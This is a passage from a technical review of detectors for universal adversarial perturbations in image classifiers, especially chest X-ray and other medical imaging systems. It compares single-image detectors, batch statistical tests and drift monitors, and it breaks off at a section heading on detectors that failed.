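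Nearly orthogonal patterns can still resemble one another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves point out that the five patterns look alike. An inner product compares two patterns pixel by pixel, so it can miss a shared texture. For example, shifting a pattern of regular stripes sideways by a quarter of the stripe spacing reduces its overlap with the original to zero, although the stripes are the same. A detector that has stored the first pattern would miss the second, while one that measures the energy at that stripe spacing would catch both. To find out which kind of detector they have built, researchers must test it on patterns that were absent from its training, not just on new images.

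### Removing the pattern and examining what came out

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, describe what they call the first defence dedicated to these attacks. They place a small network, the perturbation rectifying network, in front of the classifier to turn each image into a corrected image of the same size. They keep the classifier's weights fixed and train the rectifying network to correct clean and attacked images so that the classifier gives each one the label it gives the clean original.

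The detector then examines what the rectifying network removed. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the corrected image from the original and convert the difference to greyscale.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which splits the difference into waves much as a Fourier transform does.
3. Take the logarithm of the size of each wave, ignoring its sign.
4. Pass these numbers to a support vector machine trained to separate clean images from attacked ones.

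If the detector flags an image, the classifier receives the corrected version. Otherwise it receives the original, because correcting clean images sometimes lowered accuracy by 1% to 2%.

Ignoring the signs probably helps the detector recognize new patterns, because two patterns made of the same waves with different signs give the detector the same numbers even if they are orthogonal.

For each of three classifiers of ordinary photographs, Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 patterns with a maximum change of 10 grey levels per pixel ($p=\infty$) and 25 with a norm of 2,000 ($p=2$), which is about 5.2 grey levels root-mean-square. Every pattern had a fooling rate of at least 80%, and no two of the same type had an overlap above 0.15. They trained the detector on 20 patterns of each type and tested it on the other five, using 10,000 photographs that were also absent from training.

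Akhtar and colleagues had only 20 patterns, and computing hundreds would have taken too long, so they mixed the 20 at random to make 230 more. These add less variety than 230 separately computed patterns would, since they are combinations of the same 20. The paper shows two of them, which have overlaps of 0.71 and 0.83 with the nearest of the original 20.

The table gives the detector's accuracy on an equal mixture of clean and attacked photographs. "Same type" means that the training and test patterns had the same kind of size limit.

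| Classifier | $p=2$ patterns, same type | $p=2$ patterns, other type | $p=\infty$ patterns, same type | $p=\infty$ patterns, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 98.1% | 84.2% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| VGG-F | 92.5% | 92.5% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.6% | 92.4% | 98.5% | 81.3% |

The same-type results are good evidence that a detector can recognize universal patterns it wasn't trained on. They don't show how often it would raise false alarms, because an accuracy of 92.5% on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 15%.

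Accuracy fell sharply in two of the six tests with the other type of pattern. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the 81.3% accuracy for GoogLeNet to its fainter patterns. These $p=\infty$ patterns had an average norm of about 2,400, compared with about 2,850 for the other two networks. But this detector had trained on even fainter patterns, with a norm of 2,000, so faintness can't be the whole explanation. The two types probably also differ in texture.

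The test patterns were also more similar to the training patterns than an overlap of 0.15 suggests. If 20 training patterns are orthogonal and a new pattern overlaps each of them by 0.15, a combination of the 20 can overlap the new pattern by 0.67. In the same-type tests, the training and test patterns also came from the same search method, run on the same network.

Akhtar and colleagues also ran a harder test, with training patterns from one network and test patterns from another. They report the share of its clean accuracy that the classifier keeps on the mixture, which depends on both the detector and the correction. With no defence, this share would be roughly 60%. It was 92% to 97% with a defence trained for the network it protected, and 74% to 95% with one trained for a different network. The lowest figure came from a defence trained on GoogLeNet patterns and used to protect CaffeNet.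 The defence therefore transfers partly between networks, and Akhtar and colleagues found that it transfers better when their architectures are similar.

### Measuring excess activation

In *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) present HyperNeuron, a feature-level detector that looks for unusually strong activations in the hidden layers. They expected universal perturbations to produce such activations because a single pattern has to outweigh the content of thousands of different images to change their predicted class.

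One layer of an image classifier produces many feature maps. Each is a grid that records how strongly one learned feature appears at each position in the image. HyperNeuron reduces each map to a single number $A_j(x)$, either the mean or the standard deviation over the grid. This makes it practical to run, since the full activations of one layer for 100 images can take 22 gigabytes and the reduced numbers take 0.6 megabytes. It then compares each number with its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over clean images:

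$$z_j(x)=\frac{A_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

The final score is the average of the highest few per cent of these values. The detector flags an image if the score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using clean images to get the desired false-alarm rate.

For the main experiments, Co and colleagues protected a ResNet-50 that classifies ordinary photographs. They used 50,000 clean photographs as the baseline, but needed attacked images to choose three settings: the layer, the kind of average, and the percentage of values to keep. They made these images with universal patterns designed to maximize the activations of a particular layer. The mean in the eighth of the network's 16 blocks worked best.

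This detector has only three settings, too few to store a pattern, so it is more likely than most to recognize universal perturbations in general. Co and colleagues also tested it on kinds of pattern they had not used to choose the settings, and detection rates were high for all of them. Some patterns were made by maximizing the classifier's errors directly, and some by attacking a different network. Others were Perlin noise, a computer graphics texture that an attacker can generate without access to the classifier's weights.

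One pattern with a maximum change of 8 grey levels made the classifier mislabel 83.5% of photographs, and the detector's AUC against it was 0.95. Five targeted patterns at 10 grey levels gave AUCs of 0.940 to 0.991, although these appear to be the best values over all layers, and a defender couldn't pick the best layer in advance. Fainter patterns were harder to detect but caused fewer errors, which Co and colleagues call a trade-off between detectability and universality.

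They also tested patches, for which the best setting was the standard deviation in the last block. The table gives the share of attacked photographs that the classifier got wrong and the detector missed, with each detector at a 5% false-alarm rate. The last row gives the share of clean photographs that the system classified correctly and did not flag.

| | No detector | Middle-block detector | Last-block detector | Both |
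|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-image patterns | 80.3% | 14.4% | 78.9% | 13.5% |
| Patches | 88.7% | 86.6% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Clean photographs | 76.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% | 72.9% |

The middle-block detector stops 82% of the errors caused by full-image patterns and almost none of those caused by patches. The last-block detector does the reverse. Combining them works well against both attacks, but the excess can appear at different depths, so a third kind of universal attack might produce it in a block that neither detector examines.

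Running both detectors adds 0.86 milliseconds per image to a classification time of 1.18 milliseconds. Co and colleagues contrast this with *SentiNet* (2020), which takes about two seconds and detects patches and other localized attacks without needing prior examples. A radiology department could probably tolerate either delay. On patches covering about a quarter of the image, SentiNet detected 98.5% with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, and HyperNeuron detected 94.9% with a false-alarm rate of 5.0%, though the two were tested on different classifiers.

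The most encouraging result for medicine comes from tests on a program that finds advertisements in screenshots of web pages. Co and colleagues attacked it with universal perturbations whose maximum change ranged from 0.3 to 8 grey levels. HyperNeuron detected them with AUCs above 0.99 at several layers, even when they were faint. Web pages contain large plain areas, so clean activations may vary less than they do for photographs. If that is what helped, the method could also work well on chest X-rays, because they look much alike, but the paper includes no medical images.

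An attack doesn't have to raise activations in every layer. *TwinNet* (2018) compared 5,000 clean photographs with attacked versions in a layer near the classifier's output, and found the attacked ones packed more tightly around the centre. The collapse in the pathology study was similar. HyperNeuron's success may therefore depend on finding a layer where the pattern raises activations.

TwinNet's detector adds a second classifier that shares the first one's early layers. The second classifier learns to give a clean image the wrong label that the first would give the attacked version. The two outputs should therefore be similar for an attacked image and different for a clean one. The test attacks were six published patterns, each computed for a different architecture, which is too few to conclude much about the variety of patterns an attacker could choose from.

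### A likelihood-ratio test for targeted patterns

At the University of Illinois, Goel and Moulin approached the problem through statistical decision theory. The work became the basis of a doctoral thesis, Goel (2022), *Locally optimal detection and randomization defenses against universal adversarial perturbations*. They assume that the attacker picks a target class $t$ and then draws a pattern $h$ at random from a distribution $\nu(h\mid t)$ of patterns that work for that class. With $p_0$ for the density of clean images and $\varepsilon$ for the strength of the pattern, the detector has to choose between two hypotheses:

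$$H_0:\ x\sim p_0,\qquad H_1:\ x\sim p_{\varepsilon,t}\ \text{ for some class } t,$$

$$\text{where}\quad p_{\varepsilon,t}(x)=\int p_0(x-\varepsilon h)\,d\nu(h\mid t).$$

The integral averages over all the patterns the attacker might have drawn. For a faint pattern, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio depends on $\nu$ only through the mean pattern $\bar h_t$ for each class. The detector computes this ratio for every class and keeps the largest value:

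$$T(x)=\max_t\left(-\bar h_t^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla\ln p_0(x)\right).$$

The detector raises an alarm if $T(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets to meet the permitted false-alarm rate. The test is called locally optimal because it approximates the best possible test for each class as the perturbation's strength approaches zero.

In place of the unknown $p_0$, Goel and Moulin use the normal model of 8 × 8 tiles described earlier. They apply it to a greyscale copy of the image, with the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ for every tile. The statistic then becomes

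$$T(x)=\max_t\sum_i(\bar h_t)_i^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x_i-\mu),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th tile of the image and $(\bar h_t)_i$ is the matching tile of the mean pattern.

Training has two stages. The first estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from images and $\bar h_t$ from computed patterns. The second adjusts these estimates and the threshold to separate clean images from attacked ones. This adjustment matters because real tiles are neither independent nor normally distributed. The adjusted values need not describe real images accurately.

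Goel and Moulin compared this detector with the one based on the rectifying network and with a simpler design from *Are Image-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Face Recognition Difficult to Detect?* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). The simpler design used principal component analysis to summarize each picture of a face and a support vector machine to classify the summary, and it had low error rates on nontargeted patterns. The table gives accuracy on equal mixtures of clean and attacked pictures, as a range over three classifiers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 32 × 32 pictures of everyday objects.

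| Dataset | Patterns per class | Locally optimal test | Rectifying network | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 97.4–97.8% | 96.5–97.5% | 60–68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 94.7–98.6% | 94.9–96.6% | 58–67% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 95.3–98.1% | 94.0–97.9% | 50% |

On ImageNet, the principal-component detector did no better than guessing, probably because its classifier is linear. It multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it measures the image along only one direction. That can work if all the patterns push images the same way, but with two patterns for each of 1,000 classes, there are 2,000 patterns pushing in many different directions. The locally optimal test avoids this problem by using a separate mean pattern for each class.

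Its advantage over the rectifying network is small and disappears on three of the nine classifiers. However, the follow-up paper, *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, reports that it runs at least 100 times faster. That paper also derives an approximate lower bound on the detection probability, which is close to the probability measured in the experiments.

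The weak point is the mean pattern, which may overlap little with the individual patterns. If the patterns for one class were orthogonal and of equal size, the mean of $m$ of them would have an overlap of only $1/\sqrt m$ with each one, or 0.71 for two patterns and 0.14 for fifty. It would have no overlap with a new pattern orthogonal to all of them. The high accuracy on CIFAR-10, despite 50 patterns per class, suggests either that patterns with the same target share a common component or that the second training stage found some other regularity. A common component is plausible, since each pattern has to produce evidence for the same class on many images, but Goel and Moulin don't report the overlaps.

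They also do not describe setting any patterns aside for the test. They kept 10,000 ImageNet photographs out of training, but appear to have used the same patterns in training and testing. These results therefore show that the detector recognizes thousands of known patterns on new images. The earlier experiment by Akhtar and colleagues is stronger evidence about whether the detector would recognize a new pattern.

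Adapting the test to chest X-rays would be simple in some ways, because a two-class classifier needs only two mean patterns and a defender could compute many examples of each. A pattern that swaps the two diagnoses has no single target, though, so it would need its own mean pattern. The assumption that all tiles follow the same distribution also fits X-rays badly, because a tile in a black corner looks very different from one on the spine. Since chest X-rays show the body in roughly the same position, a defender could instead estimate a separate distribution for each part of the image.

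### The chest X-ray detector and the pattern it trained on

Pandey and Merill's design, in *Securing AI-Driven Medical Diagnostics*, is the closest to a hospital's problem. They imagine a patient who alters their own chest X-ray to get a false COVID-19 diagnosis, perhaps to obtain paid sick leave. They use a small public collection of X-rays in three classes (COVID-19, viral pneumonia and normal), with 251 images for training and 66 for testing.

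Pandey and Merill simulated an attacker with no access to the hospital's classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 as a stand-in, computed one universal perturbation against it, and added that perturbation to X-rays given to two other networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. Accuracy fell by roughly 36% and 60%, respectively. EfficientNetB0 classified every attacked normal and pneumonia X-ray as COVID-19.

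The detector is a neural network made only of linear layers and a standard nonlinearity. Pandey and Merill first varied the training X-rays with flips, small rotations and changes of brightness, to imitate differences between hospitals. They then added the universal pattern to make a balanced set of clean and attacked images. On test X-rays, the detector was 95% accurate for the universal pattern. It was 72% accurate for PGD, an attack it was not trained on.

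Pandey and Merill computed a single universal pattern from the training X-rays, trained the detector on it, and used the same pattern to attack the test X-rays. The 95% result therefore measures how well the detector finds a known pattern in new X-rays.

A detector of this type could get that result by storing the pattern in its weights. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the pixels, and if one set of weights matches the pattern, the sum is the same projection that works so well when the defender has a copy of the pattern. Flipping and rotating the X-rays wouldn't interfere, because the pattern was added afterwards, always in the same place.

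Pandey and Merill suspect instead that the accuracy was high because the pattern was too large, since the classifier labelled nearly all the attacked X-rays as COVID-19. But universal patterns often drive images into one dominant class without being especially large. Pandey and Merill's limit of 0.01 is about 2.6 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, which is less than the chest X-ray pattern of Hirano and colleagues.

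The detector's 72% accuracy on PGD is less impressive than it sounds. If each test X-ray appeared once clean and once attacked, and both tests used the same clean images, then 95% accuracy on the universal pattern means a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. In that case, 72% accuracy on PGD means that the detector caught only 44% to 54% of those attacks. That is still well above the false-alarm rate, so the detector must have learned something that the two attacks share.

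The traits the two attacks share may be specific to this experiment, because both attacks used gradients from the same ResNet-18 and the same size limit. The PGD attack also had a step size of 1, a hundred times the limit. If both numbers are on the same scale, each step would push nearly every pixel as far as the limit allows, making the attack stronger and coarser than a usual PGD attack. The sample is also small, with only 132 decisions in each test under the same assumption.

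Researchers could run a better experiment with few resources by computing several dozen patterns with different sample images, search methods and stand-in networks, then training the detector on some and testing it on the rest. The collection should include patterns made from ordinary photographs, because Minagi and colleagues showed that these also work against medical classifiers. Leaving one search method out of training at a time would show whether the detector recognizes universal patterns in general or only those from the methods it was trained on.

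### Related work from 2025

Most of the detectors for full-image patterns described here date from 2017 to 2022, and several of the classifiers they protected were already old then. Some work from 2025 appears to continue this line but addresses related problems. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, use "universal" to mean that the detector should work against any kind of attack. They adapt CLIP, a large network trained on images and text, to learn a compact description of clean photographs and flag departures from it. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* makes the classifier more resistant to universal patterns instead of detecting them.

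*SpaNN* (2025) presents a patch detector that, unlike the one in the chest X-ray study, was tested on a different patch from the one used in training. Its developers trained it on a published patch at 32 × 32 pixels. They tested it on a universal patch at 50 × 50 pixels, designed to make a classifier report an electric guitar. They report that detection remained good on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, whether the attacker used one patch or several. They also tested a version that trains without any patch attacks. These results can't be extended to faint full-image patterns.

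## Can comparing many images reveal what one image does not?

The detectors described so far test one image at a time. A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every image it is applied to, so a pattern too faint to recognize in one X-ray may become noticeable when the defender compares a hundred of them.

The standard tool is a two-sample test. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images and collects incoming images in a window, such as the last 50 images or the last 30 days. The test has four steps:

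1. Compute a statistic that measures how much the window differs from the reference set.
2. Pool the two groups, shuffle the images, and split them into two new groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic for the new groups, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Raise an alarm if the original value is higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

If the window is clean, the group an image started in doesn't matter, so the original value is like any of the shuffled ones and falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This limit on the false-alarm rate holds for any statistic and requires no attacked images. But it holds only if clean windows come from the same distribution as the reference set, and a new scanner changes the distribution just as an attack does.

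Even a guaranteed 5% false alarm rate may be too high. A hospital that tested one clean window a day would get about 18 false alarms a year. It can choose a lower rate, but that reduces the test's power, which is the share of attacked windows that trigger an alarm.

### What maximum mean discrepancy measures

The usual statistic is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $\kappa(x,y)$, a function that scores how similar two images are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, gives 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. With $x$ and $x'$ for two reference images and $y$ and $y'$ for two images from the window,

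$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)].$$

The first two terms measure how similar images are within each group, and the last measures how similar they are across groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, they cancel only in that case. The defender estimates each expectation by averaging over pairs of images.

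The simplest kernel multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the products. MMD is then just the distance between the two average images. If the attacker adds the pattern $\delta$ to a share $f$ of the images in the window, the average moves by $f\delta$, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=f^2\|\delta\|^2.$$

The square of $f$ appears because the evidence comes from pairs of images. If 10% of the images are attacked, only about one pair in 100 has the pattern in both.

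### Looking for a pattern that two images share

In the earlier example, a pattern of 1 grey level lay in independent noise of 5 grey levels, for a ratio of $r=0.2$. Measuring the noise energy of a single image failed because the dose varied. Suppose the defender instead takes the noise residuals of two attacked images and correlates them pixel by pixel. The expected correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}=\frac{0.04}{1.04}\approx 0.038.$$

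The correlation between two clean images averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/299$, or 0.0033, for 89,401 independent pixels. The shared pattern raises the correlation to about 11 standard deviations above zero, so a defender can detect it from two images without having a copy of the pattern or knowing the normal noise level. A lower dose weakens the evidence by adding noise. When the noise is 10 grey levels, the correlation falls to 0.0099, or 3 standard deviations. The added noise doesn't cause false alarms, because the correlation between clean images still averages zero.

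In real residuals, neighbouring pixels vary together, which leaves fewer independent values. With a tenth as many, the correlation of 0.038 would be only 3.6 standard deviations above chance. Filtering also leaves traces of anatomy, and ribs lie in roughly the same place in most chest X-rays, so residuals can correlate even without a perturbation.

A more serious problem is that clean images from one X-ray detector also share a pattern. Some of the detector's pixels are always slightly more sensitive than others, which produces fixed-pattern noise. The grid that blocks scattered X-rays can leave faint lines, and many images carry the same text labels. If these shared features add up to 0.5 grey levels, every pair of images from that machine has a correlation of about 0.01. If an attacker adds the 1-grey-level pattern to 10 images out of 100, the average correlation over all pairs rises by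 only 0.00035.

A reference set from the same machine removes most of this background, because anything both groups share cancels in the MMD formula. It doesn't remove changes that happened after the defender collected the set. The attack on 10 of 100 images moves the average image by 0.1 grey levels, and a recalibration that altered the fixed pattern by the same amount would have the same effect on the statistic.

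The correlations of individual pairs contain more information than their average. A recalibration affects all pairs about equally, while the attack produces correlations near 0.038 in 45 of the 4,950 pairs. With independent noise, the highest chance correlation among the other pairs would be about 0.012, so the 45 would stand out. They would also all connect the same ten images. Unattacked images can form such a group too. For example, daily X-rays of one intensive care patient have much more in common than images of different people.

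If the ten images have been attacked, the defender can average their residuals to estimate the pattern. In the example, the estimate would have an overlap of about 0.53 with the true pattern, and projecting a new image onto the estimate would separate attacked images from clean ones by about 32 standard deviations. A batch of attacked images could therefore give the defender the copy of the pattern that single-image detectors lack, which would be useful for as long as the attacker keeps using that pattern. This calculation assumes idealized noise, and there appears to be no published test of the method on universal perturbations in medical images.

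### Testing the classifier's features

Researchers usually apply MMD to the classifier's features instead of the images' pixels. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) argues that earlier studies, including one by Carlini and Wagner, missed several factors that affect whether the test works. In a ResNet-18, it found that clean and attacked images differed most in the second-to-last fully connected layer. The resulting test, SAMMD, uses these features to measure similarity.

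This kind of test still needs a fairly large window of images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *USAD* that its power fell from 91% with 100 attacked images to 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. They argue that MMD mainly compares the centres of the two groups, while attacks often change how widely the features spread or how they respond to noise. Their method, USAD, measures both.

With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a group is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images in it. The first statistic is the squared difference between the spread of the window and that of the reference set, so it grows whether the window is more or less spread out than the reference set. For the second, Zhou and colleagues add random noise to each image 200 times and compute a covariance matrix, which describes how the image's features vary together. They then use MMD to compare the matrices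 from the two groups. USAD combines the two statistics, accounting for their correlation on clean images.

The table gives the power on CIFAR-10 against PGD with a maximum change of 4 grey levels. Every image in the window was attacked, and the permitted false-alarm rate was 5%. MMD-DUAL is a version of MMD that combines several kernels.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
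| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.832 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| Response to noise | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| Spread | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On ImageNet, with a different type of network called a vision transformer, USAD reached a power of 1.000 against four of five attacks that changed each pixel by only 1 grey level. The spread statistic alone detected the fifth attack, FGSM, only moderately well, so the two statistics are worth combining.

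All five attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, which makes them hard to detect with tests that look for a common shift. The ranking in the table might change if every image carried the same pattern.

### When only a few images are attacked

An attacker who wants to alter one patient's diagnosis has no reason to attack the whole window. Zhou and colleagues also tested mixed windows, with a stronger PGD attack of 8 grey levels and a reference set of 100 images. The table shows USAD's power.

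| Share of images attacked | Window of 50 | Window of 200 | Window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.889 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.319 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

At 2%, the test does little better than the 5% of alarms it would raise on clean windows. Larger windows help less than one might expect, partly because the reference set is small. According to the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, power depends on the effective sample size

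$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{n+m}$$

for a reference set of $n$ images and a window of $m$. Halving the share of attacked images requires about four times the effective sample size. With 100 reference images, enlarging the window from 50 to 1,000 raises it only from 33 to 91, and no window can take it above 100. A hospital with thousands of archived images could do better.

A defender could also screen the images with a single-image detector before running a batch test. Suppose the detector flags half of the attacked images and 5% of the clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 images are attacked, it flags about 5 attacked images and 50 clean ones. Attacked images then make up about 9% of the batch being tested, instead of 1%. The reference set would have to consist of clean images flagged by the same detector. Otherwise, the batch test would raise an alarm because of the screening itself.

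### Which statistic suits a universal pattern

A spread statistic with a Gaussian kernel depends only on the differences between images. If every image in the window carries the universal pattern, the pattern changes only their average, so a statistic computed from pixels would miss the attack almost completely. MMD is the natural choice in that case.

Mixed windows behave differently. For a share $f$ of attacked images, a formula from Zhou and colleagues implies that a pure shift raises the spread by

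$$f(1-f)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2,$$

where MMD compares fully attacked images with clean ones. The increase is largest when half the images carry the pattern, because the window then contains two separate groups.

Features don't have to move together in this way. The pathology pattern changed both their centre and their spread. A batch test can measure these changes separately, so they can't offset each other as they can in a single-image distance score. Suppose the 128 features of one class are independent and normally distributed, and the attack halves their standard deviations. Their total variance then drops by 75%, while in a clean group of 20 images it would fluctuate by only about 3%.

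The noise statistic could also detect universal patterns that withstand random noise. A detector that only checks whether noise changes the prediction would miss these. USAD compares the whole distribution of responses, so features that vary unusually little under noise also count as evidence.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that USAD doesn't target a pure shift of the centre and that a defender could add MMD to it. In their tests, adding it lowered the power from 0.769 to 0.611 against a PGD attack of 1 grey level. That attack gives each image its own perturbation, so the result is a poor guide to what MMD would add against a universal perturbation.

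Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, although their experiment involved no attack. They added the same vector to the features of every chest X-ray, which is what a universal perturbation would do if the network responded to it identically in every patient. They used MMD tests to compare 200 altered X-rays with 200 unaltered ones from the same pool. One test used 64 principal components of the features and the other used the network's five diagnostic scores.

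Six of the vectors left every score unchanged. The feature test detected all six, and the score test detected none. These vectors can't be attacks, because they don't change the diagnoses. When Badea and colleagues chose vectors outside the 64 components, the feature test missed all six. A defender who compresses the features therefore risks discarding the direction in which an attack moves them.

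Vectors that do change the scores are closer to a real attack. On two DenseNet-121 networks, the feature test detected five of six such vectors and the score test detected three. On two other architectures, the feature test detected none of six, while the score test detected the four larger ones. These vectors were the smallest that produced the chosen change in the scores, which made them especially hard to detect from the features. Neither test was reliably better, so it would be sensible for a hospital to run both.

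### Telling an attack from a benign shift

Badea and colleagues also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them, rotating them, or changing their brightness or contrast. Across two networks, the feature test flagged 97% of cases and the score test flagged 52%. The feature test flagged 90% even for the mildest changes, so it will catch many things besides attacks.

Zhou and colleagues examined the same problem with CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection of clean pictures in the CIFAR-10 classes. The spread statistic flagged 9.75% of these clean windows and the noise statistic 7.77%, both above the permitted 5%. Attacked windows gave much larger values. With the threshold raised so that only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 windows were flagged, each statistic still detected more than 99% of windows attacked with PGD at 4 grey levels.

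They suggest testing whether the window's distribution is close enough to the reference set's, instead of whether the two are identical. A hospital could set the threshold from past changes of scanner or protocol. But those changes may alter X-rays far more than two sets of similar photographs differ from each other, and every image in these attacked windows was perturbed. The wide margin may disappear when the shift is larger and the attack affects fewer patients.

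### Counting the diagnoses

A much simpler monitor tracks how often the classifier gives each diagnosis. Universal patterns tend to push images into a few dominant classes, which should change these rates. The number of images needed to detect the change depends on the pattern's effect. Suppose a classifier normally labels 30% of chest X-rays as pneumonia and an attacker adds a pattern to 10% of them. The table shows the new rate and roughly how many X-rays it takes for the change to reach three standard deviations.

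| Effect of the pattern on attacked X-rays | Pneumonia rate | X-rays needed |
|---|---|---|
| All classified as pneumonia | 37% | 390 |
| The two diagnoses swapped | 34% | 1,200 |
| All classified as normal | 27% | 2,100 |

An attack that hides disease is the hardest to notice because most X-rays are classified as normal anyway. The calculation assumes the rate is otherwise stable, but pneumonia rates rise in winter and differ between wards.

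An attack is easier to detect when it pushes images into a rare class. In the skin-lesion study by Hirano and colleagues, about 1% of the training photographs showed a dermatofibroma, one of the two classes to which most attacked images were assigned. A clean window of 100 photographs would contain about one. If an attacker altered ten photographs and half of those were classified as dermatofibroma, the count would rise to about six. Fewer than one in a thousand clean windows would reach that count by chance.

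The classifier's scores contain more information than its final labels. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, point out that scores can drift for some time before they cross the threshold that changes a label. Scores might also reveal an attack that swaps two equally common diagnoses without changing their rates, for example if the classifier becomes unusually confident. But some patterns could swap the diagnoses and still leave the overall distribution of scores much the same.

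### What hospital monitors have caught and missed

Hospitals have a reason to monitor their images even if nobody attacks them, because changes in equipment or patients can make a classifier less accurate. The same monitoring could also detect a universal perturbation, and the published tests show how much data it might need.

CheXstray compares each 30-day window of chest X-rays with a reference set, moving the window forward one day at a time and skipping windows with fewer than 150 exams. It compares the metadata stored with each image, the compressed representation from a variational autoencoder, and the classifier's scores. It measures differences in continuous values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and differences in categories such as sex or viewing angle with a chi-squared statistic. It combines the results into one number,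 giving more weight to measurements that correlated with the classifier's accuracy in earlier data.

Soin and colleagues tested the method on a year of X-rays from a Spanish hospital, with about 950 images in an average window. They added side views to a stream meant for frontal ones, mixed in three children's X-rays for every original exam, and replaced the normal stream with cases that were difficult for the classifier. The combined number shifted each time, even for the children's X-rays, which had no metadata. These changes were drastic, so the tests don't show whether the monitor would detect a faint pattern in a tenth of the images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* reports detecting similarly large changes, including a switch from adult to children's X-rays, in a simulation with 100 images a day for 60 days.

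Smaller changes can require thousands of images. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. The researchers applied MMD to features from an autoencoder, to the classifier's 14 outputs, and to both together. They looked for the arrival of COVID-19 by comparing samples of 500 images from 30-day periods, with 30 days between them. The combined test detected the change, but late. The classifier's average AUC hardly moved, so a hospital that tracked only that measure would have missed the change.

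Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially, with 4,000 images in each group. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase for patients aged 65 or over and a 40% increase for male patients. With 500 images, it missed the increase in men at every level they tried. The hospital group produced about 130 usable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 would take about a month. At the rate in the Spanish data, it would take about four months.

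The autoencoder may be the weak point of both monitors in detecting universal perturbations. If it keeps only the anatomy, it discards a fine-grained pattern before the test begins, and comparing more images cannot recover it. The classifier's outputs are more promising, because an attack has to change them to succeed. In the experiments by Kore and colleagues, outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as outputs and autoencoder features together.

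Metadata could help explain an alarm. If the scores shift in the same week that the records show a new scanner or a different mix of patients, the cause is probably not an attack. A shift without any such change deserves a closer look, although Soin and colleagues note that equipment and patients can also change in ways the metadata don't record. The defender could then use USAD to rank the images by how much each contributes to the statistic, and examine the highest-ranked first. By that time, the classifier will already have diagnosed most of the patients in the window.

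## Do the detectors hold up against an attacker who knows about them?

Nearly all the detection rates given so far come from attacks designed without considering the detector. These rates show how often existing attacks leave the trace the detector relies on, but not whether an attacker could cause the same errors without leaving it. This matters less when the detector is used to find benign shifts, because a new scanner doesn't change its behaviour in response to being monitored. An attacker can respond by designing an attack with knowledge of the detector, which is called an adaptive attack.

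### What a fair test requires

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but doesn't have the trained detector or its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. A detection rate means little unless the researchers state which of these attackers they simulated.

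The simulated attack must also target the classifier and the detector together, because it succeeds only if it changes the diagnosis without being detected. The most informative measure is therefore the share of images on which this happens. For a universal perturbation, researchers should compute new patterns after finalizing the detector's settings, just as Hirano and colleagues computed new patterns against each retrained classifier.

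These tests have to be run at a fixed false-alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms. Two of the detectors they tested caught 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 40% of clean pictures.

Lorenz and colleagues propose testing detectors at four levels. The first uses strong standard attacks, the second uses several models and realistic images, the third covers how the method would counter a known attack strategy, and the fourth uses adaptive attacks. Most of the 16 detectors in their experiments did badly at the first level. Lorenz and colleagues don't consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for out-of-distribution detectors. That is reasonable for tools meant mainly to catch benign shifts, but a hospital that buys one for security needs testing at the fourth level.

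### Ten detectors that failed

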